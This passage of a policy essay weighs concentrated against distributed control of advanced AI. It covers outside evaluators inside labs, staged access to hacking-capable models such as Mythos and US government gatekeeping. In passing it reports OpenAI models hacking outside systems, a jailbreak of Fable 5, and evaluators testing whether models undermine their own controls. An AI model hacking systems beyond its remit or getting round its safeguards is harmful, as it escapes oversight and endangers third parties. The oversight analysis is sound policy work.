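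Finally, outsiders would lose the means to notice what is happening inside. Journalists and regulators learn a lot from employees. If AI systems keep the logs, write the incident reports and answer the press, a board sees only what those systems and their managers pass on.

Automated researchers could concentrate power even if they worked no faster than people and were merely cheaper. A company would still have a reason to replace its staff or move them off the important work, and competitors doing the same would put pressure on it to follow. Control would end up with a few executives, senior research directors and perhaps government officials. Even if they had no bad intentions, one person is easier to bribe, threaten or replace than a whole team. A government that wanted to seize the company would also no longer need the company's engineers to cooperate.

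Automation could also strengthen the checks inside a company for a while. A company may hire more employees if AI makes each one more productive, and it could assign automated researchers to audit its own decisions. People still worked with Claude on more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research in August, so many employees can see what is going on there. The argument that automation weakens these checks is about what happens as that share falls.

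A laboratory would have trouble using its research to seize power because it has no army. It would need a head of state to take part, or armed forces that had already handed much of their work to AI. That makes a coup by a company alone less likely than one by a political leader who controls a national project.

### Whether discovery needs many explorers

There is also an economic argument for having many holders. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that breakthroughs come from decentralized exploration, while central direction is good at improving what people already know how to do.

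His evidence is historical. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into space, but fell behind as computers spread. It ran its microelectronics from Zelenograd, a centrally controlled hub, while firms in Silicon Valley experimented freely. By 1980 Japanese autoworkers were 17% more productive than American ones, but about two-thirds of Japanese research spending went into improving processes, and the country stalled when innovation moved to software. French planning and Italian state companies helped Western Europe while it was catching up, then held it back. In the United States, antitrust policy pushed IBM to sell its software separately and broke up the telephone company AT&T, which let new firms in.

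Suppose a problem has ten plausible approaches, only one of which works, and nobody knows which. A holder that tries three has a 30% chance of success. If five holders each choose three approaches independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. If all five choose the same three, perhaps because they asked the same AI model for advice, the chance falls back to 30%. A single holder with enough capacity could also try all ten, so the argument also depends on Frey's claim, based on the historical cases, that central organizations usually don't do this.

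Those cases compare whole economies, which differed in much more than who chose the research projects. Later results have also weakened Frey's evidence about AI. He took language models' low scores on a reasoning test as a sign that making them bigger was not enough. About a year later, one company's internal model had produced hundreds of new mathematical results on targets the company chose. A single holder seems able to explore widely in fields where a computer can check the answers.

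Frey's argument is better suited to problems where the relevant knowledge is scattered. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that central planners lack essential local knowledge. An automated researcher can read every published paper on infection control, but only the nurses on a ward may know why nobody uses the new masks.

A centralizer can accept all of this and still want concentration, because slowing discovery also slows dangerous discoveries. Frey asks how to get the most innovation, not how to get it in a safe order. The history he describes may even favor central coordination for one part of the problem, installing air filters and replacing encryption, because this is predictable work with a known goal, much like the work at which Japan and postwar France excelled.

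Frey's remedies are also milder than open weights. He estimated in 2025 that the Microsoft-OpenAI alliance held about 70% of the commercial market for language models and that Nvidia supplied about 92% of the specialized chips. He wants to keep such markets open by limiting noncompete agreements and resisting regulations that protect established firms. Competition among several companies would satisfy most of his argument.

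### When the government is the threat

Competition among several companies may not be enough to protect people under authoritarian rule. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident planning the next day's protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company can read her questions, and a government can demand them or a spy can steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, her questions aren't sent to anyone.

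Closed models also usually require a credit card from a bank the company trusts, which excludes billions of people. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has trained dozens of prominent activists to use AI. These activists have built online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

Gladstein concedes that running everything locally is still at an early stage. Models small enough for a phone are too weak for the personal agents that activists need. But the tasks he describes call for a private and reasonably capable assistant, not the best automated researcher. As a compromise, a government that wanted to protect dissidents could allow open weights for models somewhat behind the frontier, and developers could still withhold help with designing pathogens.

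His case is not very reassuring about the overall balance of power, because the secret police can download the same model and will usually have more computers. Open weights give a dissident privacy and a tool that nobody can switch off, but they don't make her as powerful as the government.

### How wide access could still end in domination

The same problem arises for research. If a hundred universities each ran ten copies of an open model, they would have 1,000 agents in total, while Anthropic was running roughly 30,000 at once in August. Spreading power would mean spreading chips as well as weights. Even the distribution of open models is becoming more concentrated. According to Gladstein, Nvidia, which supplies most AI chips, has acquired Hugging Face, a major host of open-weight models.

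An equal start may not last either. Suppose the largest holder has a third of all research capacity and doubles its capacity every year, while everyone else's grows by 80% a year. Its share reaches 46% after five years and 59% after ten. Weaker holders can join forces against a leader, as states have often done, but only if they see the danger in time. Wide access therefore needs something like antitrust policy to stop the strongest from winning outright, and someone to enforce it.

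Advocates of distribution also have to consider what restrictions people accept after a disaster. The day after the Reichstag burned in February 1933, the German government suspended civil liberties by emergency decree, and the decree stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell. A pandemic engineered with a downloaded model could cause much more fear than that fire did.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that exclusive control of AI carries a 5% chance of lasting tyranny. Wide access avoids that danger but carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and half of such catastrophes lead to lasting emergency rule. The chance of tyranny is then 5% either way, and wide access also risks mass deaths. Because a catastrophe can lead to tyranny, someone who cared only about domination might still want to restrict a few capabilities that make mass killing easy, but could reasonably oppose restricting AI research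 in general.

### Disclosing what the laboratory has

Weaker holders can react only to threats they know about. A disclosure rule could require a company to report how its best internal model compares with the best one it sells, how many copies it runs and what kinds of work they do. These reports wouldn't reveal how to build the model, and the company could still decide what to research. At present outsiders often depend on luck, as Dor Minzer did when friends told him the rumor about OpenAI's proof.

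A disclosure rule would be failing if the public kept learning about internal models from leaks and accidents. Another warning sign would be if a company's discoveries improved dramatically while its reported scores hardly changed.

### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

Someone also has to check that the disclosures are true. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* showed that this is possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

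Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six people from METR access close to an employee's, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. It said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but the evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can tell the public when it does so.

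Such access can reveal what a company's public statements leave out. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the company sounded less certain in the private version that METR read, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

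Doubling matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company will count progress as dramatically accelerated when it runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. So the evaluators could make the disagreement public, but Anthropic still decides when the threshold applies.

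Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges thinks the rules that bind accountants would probably disqualify it. METR also has too few people, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Anthropic published its terms a month later, and its promise not to veto reports answers part of the complaint. But Anthropic can apparently still dismiss METR, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

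The size of METR's team supports Gyges's point. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the autumn assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and included about fifteen staff interviews. That was enough to estimate the pace of progress, but a team that size would be too small to watch what tens of thousands of agents were doing every day.

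OpenAI's program gives evaluators less access. Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and will give its complete report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

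Transluce's terms let it examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but bar it from publishing any results about such models. This restriction matters especially for domination because a holder could keep these systems to itself, and the public will learn nothing about them from Transluce's report.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that nobody has access to the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI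 replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By December, Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching any definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

Even full access would not help much against a coup if evaluators looked only for misbehaving models. None of the areas Apollo will examine covers what executives ask the models to do. To guard against domination, an evaluator would have to see who gives instructions to the automated researchers, how much computing power each project gets, and whether anyone has trained a model to favor particular people.

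Of the signs of failure, redactions are the easiest to track. If a company always removes most of the key evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's autumn assessment, readers have to trust the evaluator much as they would otherwise have to trust the company. It would be worse if a company ended an evaluator's access after a critical report, or if evaluators regularly learned of incidents from the newspapers.

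### Dividing authority and limiting internal use

Evaluators can report abuse, but preventing it requires that no single person can direct the whole capacity. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes software built on this principle. The operating-system core seL4 gives each component only the access its task requires, so an attacker who breaks into one component gains little. Autonomous systems that used seL4 withstood a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

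A laboratory could organize its research capacity in a similar way. Its managers would still choose the research program and so keep most of their ability to steer. But a large run on hacking or weapons-related work would need approval from people the chief executive could not dismiss, and an outside body would keep a copy of the logs. These checks would slow the work, and if approval took a week, a company responding to an attack might reasonably want an emergency exception.

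Such a system would probably break down through its exceptions. Managers might renew an emergency rule every month, or appoint friends to the approving body. A body that has never refused a request also deserves suspicion. Frey describes how loyalty displaces competence as China's government brings its economy back under central control. A laboratory that began to choose its supervisors for loyalty over competence would be losing its safeguards.

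Rules can also limit what the laboratory does with its own models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. That protects people only if the refusals also apply inside the company, where staff may have versions for testing that don't refuse. Auditors could check whether the rule holds by making forbidden requests to the internal versions and seeing whether any comply.

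A stricter rule would cap how long a company may use a model internally before outsiders get a comparable one. The cap would narrow the gap between the holder and everyone else, but it would also leave less time for defense. In the generous case for keeping a line of research closed, the laboratory had six months' head start and society had 14 months to deploy a protection. Capping the head start at two months would leave ten. In the cautious case, the head start was one month, so the cap would change nothing. The company could avoid most of the loss by giving the model to vetted outsiders when the cap runs out, instead of selling it to everyone.

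## Granting access in stages

Graded access starts with vetted users and adds others later. It keeps some of the control that centralizers want, because the developer decides who works with the capability first and for what purpose. It also puts many independent organizations to work, as supporters of wide access want. American companies and the US government tried graded access throughout 2026, mostly with AI that finds and exploits software flaws.

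### How a developer chooses who goes first

Cybersecurity specialists call the approach differential access when it is meant to give defenders an advantage over attackers. A developer would take six steps:

1. Assess how much the model could help attackers and defenders, including after someone has retrained it or connected it to other tools.
2. Set a specific goal, such as removing flaws from the open-source code that most other software depends on.
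3. Choose the defenders who can do the most toward that goal and can keep their access secure.
4. Decide whether to promote access, manage it or deny it by default.
5. Build the identity checks, usage limits and monitoring that this decision requires.
6. Widen access as safeguards improve, or as attackers get equally good tools.

It can be hard to tell whether a skill is offensive or defensive. Defenders, for example, often need to turn a flaw into a working attack to prove that it deserves immediate repair. A developer that blocked all requests to build attacks would leave defenders with long lists of suspected flaws and no good way to sort them. It could instead let a few users build attacks and give everyone else a narrower tool that finds flaws and suggests repairs.

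Promoting access suits models with modest capabilities. It can mean an open release, or discounts and early access for defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt the model. Managing access means checking who users are and what they do, and giving some of them more permissions than others. Denying access by default means only a select few get the model, which in the extreme case would be only the developer and governments.

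A developer can treat different kinds of defender differently:

| Type of defender | Example | Reason to give it access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defender | The maker of a widely used operating system | Its repairs protect millions of others | Attackers would gain a lot by hijacking its access |
| Critical organization with weak security | A rural hospital or water utility | An attack on it could cost lives | It may be unable to use the model well or keep its access secure |
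| Force multiplier | An independent security researcher or a startup | It finds flaws in other people's systems or builds tools for them | The developer may struggle to tell it from an attacker |

A water utility with one IT employee can't do much with a model that reports hundreds of possible security flaws. The model's owner, or a security company it trusts, could instead attack the utility's systems with permission and hand over a short list of urgent repairs.

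The sixth step matters because, once anyone can download an equally capable model, a restriction only keeps the tool from some defenders.

### Glasswing, Daybreak and GPT-Rosalind

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026, it began with something close to denial by default, giving access to only about 50 organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. The company had concluded that AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

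On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted partners whose code many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Organizations outside the program got a weaker tool when Anthropic released Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan code and suggest repairs.

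Anthropic said it wanted to offer Mythos-level ability to everyone, but that neither it nor any other developer it knew of had strong enough safeguards. Less than two weeks later, the public could use Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the public version of a newer model, Mythos 5. The stage between vetted access and a guarded public release was therefore very short.

In its April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI treats the spread of AI hacking skills as inevitable and argues for using a temporary lead to build lasting defenses. According to TechInformed, the company proposed giving advanced models to many trusted defenders under tighter controls rather than limiting them to a small approved group. Its tiered program, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives users who pass stricter checks more capable models that refuse fewer requests. OpenAI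 also gave one of these models, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to government testers in the US and Britain.

OpenAI's Daybreak program lets security companies build its specialized GPT Cyber model into the products they sell, so defenders can benefit without running the model. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion over six months to subsidize access for essential services. Those who can sign up include community banks, nonprofits, the volunteers who maintain open-source software, state and local governments, and companies that run critical infrastructure. If 100,000 organizations shared the money equally, each would get $10,000 of access, which might pay for a lot of scanning but would not pay for staff to make the repairs.

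OpenAI also restricted a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. Graded access should work differently in biology. A few hundred laboratories could do much of the useful protective work, so a developer can keep the approved group small for longer. But early access would mostly speed up vaccine and drug design, not clinical trials, so the capability might have to stay restricted even after the defenders finish their research.

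### How Washington became a gatekeeper

On the day Glasswing expanded, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order sets up a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and to choose those partners together with the government. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

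Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities would struggle to use a powerful model alone, so the order also tells agencies to help them get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, which became known as Gold Eagle. Its tasks are to coordinate who scans which software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs should go out first. This could save a lot of work, because companies with similar models will often find the same flaw and report it to the same overworked maintainer.

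The order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that an administration could not lawfully impose it without a statute, and the order cites none.

About ten days later, the government used export control law to make Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center calls the directive a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic described it as a suspension of all access, perhaps because a company that can't check every customer's nationality has to cut everyone off to comply. A report from Amazon that someone could jailbreak the model apparently prompted the directive, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The suspension was temporary, and by early September Anthropic was selling the next version, Fable 5.1.

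The legal basis was weak. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. But a foreign customer of an AI service has only potential access to answers the model has not yet written, and the Commerce Department's export office has said that potential access does not count as releasing technology, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list. A Biden-era rule would have created an entry for model weights, but the department rescinded that rule in May 2025.

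On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The announcement came 24 days after an order that disclaimed any power to require preclearance. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentator at a Washington think tank who had predicted that the voluntary program would become compulsory in practice saw the two cases as proof.

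Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Lower-cost open models would be exempt, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. It was still unpublished by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

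On September 29 Trump signed another order, which only requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He also signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of checks the companies agreed to: internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a separate internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

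None of the accord's four layers addresses who should get a capability first or when to widen access. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves open making its steps law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would sit on a committee to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That report is a reason to doubt relying on internal controls, which are the accord's first layer.

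### What the results count

Glasswing turned up many software flaws early on. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, found about 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity. By June the first 50 or so partners together had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone repairs it and they install the repair. Mozilla's number is the strongest evidence because it counts repairs, and most copies of Firefox update themselves. Cloudflare runs its own network, so its repairs can take effect without customers doing anything. Both companies are unusually favorable cases. The total of 10,000 serious flaws averages 200 per partner. If each took an engineer one day to check and fix, a company with 20 engineers could clear them in two weeks, but a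 project with one engineer would need about ten months.

Sorting the flaws well would save much of that time. Suppose a team with Cloudflare's list could fix 200 bugs a month. Working in random order, it would fix about 80 of the 400 serious ones in two months. If it knew which ones were serious, it could fix all 400 in the same time. This is one reason defenders want models that can build working attacks.

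Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. It didn't say how many repairs users had installed, so nobody can say how much safer the public was. As an invented example, if partners had repaired 60% of the 10,000 serious flaws and installed the repairs by the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3, 4,000 would still have been open to anyone with the new model. The real share could be much higher or lower.

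The best available evidence that defenders gained more than attackers is that the partners were fixing flaws for several months while no open model matched Mythos Preview. The evidence against is the rush of critical flaws that followed in October and November, which shows that a few months of restricted access did not clear the backlog, though they may have reduced it.

Researchers could measure the gain more directly by running GLM-5.3 against products whose makers had early access to Mythos Preview and against similar products whose makers did not, then comparing how many serious flaws it finds in each group. Partners were already large and well staffed, which would explain some of any difference. Comparing the first 50 partners with the 150 who joined eight weeks later would reduce this problem but not remove it.

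### How much of the defenders' window is left

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, makes the fullest case for acting quickly. It argues that the world is in a "defender's window", a brief period in which advanced AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. It therefore calls on governments to require the companies that develop, host and deploy models, and their users, to secure the systems they control, and calls for more investment in fixing decades-old problems such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

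According to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, defenders have an advantage because they can see their own code and because the best closed models are ahead of open ones. The lead of closed models is temporary, but a company can always show a model its private source code and system designs, which an outside attacker often has to guess at. OpenAI sells the tools it urges defenders to adopt, so it has a commercial reason to stress the urgency, but the gap between closed and open models is real and short.

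Little of a restricted model's lead over open models may be left by the time people are protected. Suppose open models match a restricted one 20 weeks after its developer offers it to the first partners, roughly the interval between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. A browser maker joins immediately, and a company that makes hospital software joins eight weeks later, like Glasswing's newer partners. Apart from the eight weeks, the durations are invented.

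| Step | Browser maker (weeks) | Hospital software company (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for its group's turn | 0 | 8 |
| Vetting and contracts | 2 | 2 |
| Setting up and training staff | 1 | 3 |
| Finding and checking flaws | 4 | 4 |
| Writing and testing repairs | 3 | 5 |
| Customers installing repairs | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | 34 |
| Time left before open models match | 8 | −14 |

The browser maker has its repairs in place with almost two months to spare. The hospital company has the model to itself for seven weeks, but its customers are not protected until more than three months after attackers can download an equivalent. Even if open models took 30 weeks to catch up, the hospitals would still be protected four weeks too late.

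Even if the hospital company had joined when the browser maker did, its customers would still be six weeks late. Cutting the installation time from 12 weeks to 4 as well would put them two weeks ahead. Hospitals install updates slowly because a failed update can disable equipment that patients depend on, so they may need spare machines and staff for testing more than they need better AI.

Government review uses up part of the same 20 weeks. If the government took its full 30 days before any partner got the model, the browser maker's margin would fall from eight weeks to about four. Vetting partners during the review would recover two of the lost weeks. The 90-day review in the earlier draft of the order would make the browser maker about five weeks late unless some of the steps overlapped.

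Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. One open model came close to Mythos in about three months. Developers who plan a release around the expected length of their lead should therefore leave a large margin for error.

The window also reopens with each new generation of models, because a better model finds flaws that the last one missed. Suppose a new model every four months reveals 80 serious flaws in a company's products. If the company can fix 15 a month, 20 remain when the next model arrives, and after a year it has 60 open flaws that an attacker with the previous model could find. If it could fix 25 a month, it would finish each batch more than three weeks before the next model arrived. A permanent increase in repair capacity therefore helps more than any single period of early access.

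### Whether the restrictions mostly hurt defenders

The security researcher Joshua Saxe objects that attackers already use open models. If he is right, restricting the best closed models may hold back defenders more than anyone else. OpenAI also warns that attackers are using open-weight models to run long hacking operations. Many attacks rely on stolen passwords or on flaws that companies have known about for years, and don't need a model as good as Mythos.

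In the spring, however, open models were much weaker at the hardest hacking tasks, as the tests of Z.ai's models showed. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore denied attackers a capability they could not yet get by downloading an open model, even if withholding it made little difference to ordinary crime.

How much this matters depends on how many attackers have a good substitute. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model to everyone would let attackers do $100 million of extra damage a month and let newly admitted defenders prevent $40 million. Restricting the model is then worth $60 million a month. If attackers can already get half of their potential gain from open models, release adds only $50 million of damage and the restriction is worth $10 million. If they can get more than 60%, the restriction does more harm than good. The real threshold would be lower, because better-armed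 attackers would give defenders more attacks to stop, and excluding those defenders would do more harm.

Saxe's argument therefore gets stronger the longer a restriction lasts. It is a good reason to set an end date when the restriction begins, or to tie its end to a test of the best open model. A developer that waited for perfect safeguards before widening access could still be withholding a capability from the public months after criminals had started using it.

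### Who gets left out

Anthropic has roughly 200 partners, at most a tenth of a percent of the hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers it expects will need the most advanced tools. Smaller firms are at a disadvantage against competitors that got early access. Independent researchers are also at a disadvantage, although they often examine products whose makers have little interest in looking for flaws.

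Anthropic can reply that counting organizations is misleading when a repair to one widely used library protects everyone who uses it. Starting small also reduces the security risk. If each partner independently has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use its access, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with 50 partners, 18% with 200, and 86% with 2,000. Such a breach is less serious than a leak of the model's weights because the developer can monitor the account and shut it down, though an attacker might need only a few days.

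The reply works best for the makers of common software. It doesn't help a factory with custom control systems that no large vendor maintains, or a researcher who has found a serious flaw and needs a capable model to prove it. OpenAI's tiers and Anthropic's planned expansion of its verification program suit those cases better, provided the companies answer applications quickly, since a month's wait for approval would use up a fifth of a five-month lead.

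Developers could also let excluded researchers test code inside a supervised environment, where they see the results but can't direct the model at other targets. That would take more staff time per user than ordinary access, so it is realistic for hundreds of people but probably not for hundreds of thousands.

### Secret rules and a single gatekeeper

Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that mostly large companies had seen the August framework, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that has read the rules can plan a release around them, but a newcomer can't tell whether its model will need a review or how long the review might take. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework.

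The government has a good reason to keep some details secret. If it published the hacking test, developers could train their models to fail it, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. But it could publish the deadlines, the grounds for refusing a partner and how to appeal without revealing any test questions.

The reported exemption for cheaper open models is also hard to justify on security grounds. A model's cost is a poor guide to its ability, as the comparison of Kimi K2.5 with Grok 4 suggests, and a mistaken release of open weights can't be undone. But the exemption spares small developers a burden they could hardly bear. It also reflects a limit on American power, since Z.ai would not submit its models to the NSA. Stratfor judges that restrictions on American models could help Chinese rivals sell competing ones.

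The June block shows what can go wrong when one government decides alone. Transformer criticized it as arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had begun using the model. The administration already had a bad relationship with Anthropic, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it acted out of concern for safety or hostility to the company. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concludes that the August framework is voluntary in name only. Informal power like this may be worse for companies than official licensing, because they have no written decision to challenge.

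Leaving the choice to the companies has its own problems. They earn money from releasing models. Anthropic judged Fable 5 safe enough for the public shortly before someone reportedly got around its safeguards. A government can also have classified information about who is planning attacks, which a company can't use when deciding whom to trust.

The NSA is an awkward choice for the main gatekeeper because it hacks foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, which gives it some interest in leaving certain flaws unrepaired. Under the June order, it can get a covered model up to 30 days before other partners. The order allows for limits on how the government uses the models, but the public can't see what limits the companies negotiated.

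Sharing the decision would reduce the danger of favoritism, which also worries people who fear domination by whoever holds the technology. A civilian tester could assess the model, a separate body could choose the partners, and a rule could widen access automatically if the government misses its deadline. Testers in another country could also check the assessment. OpenAI already gives some of its cybersecurity models to both American and British testers, but Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing covered models with foreign governments.
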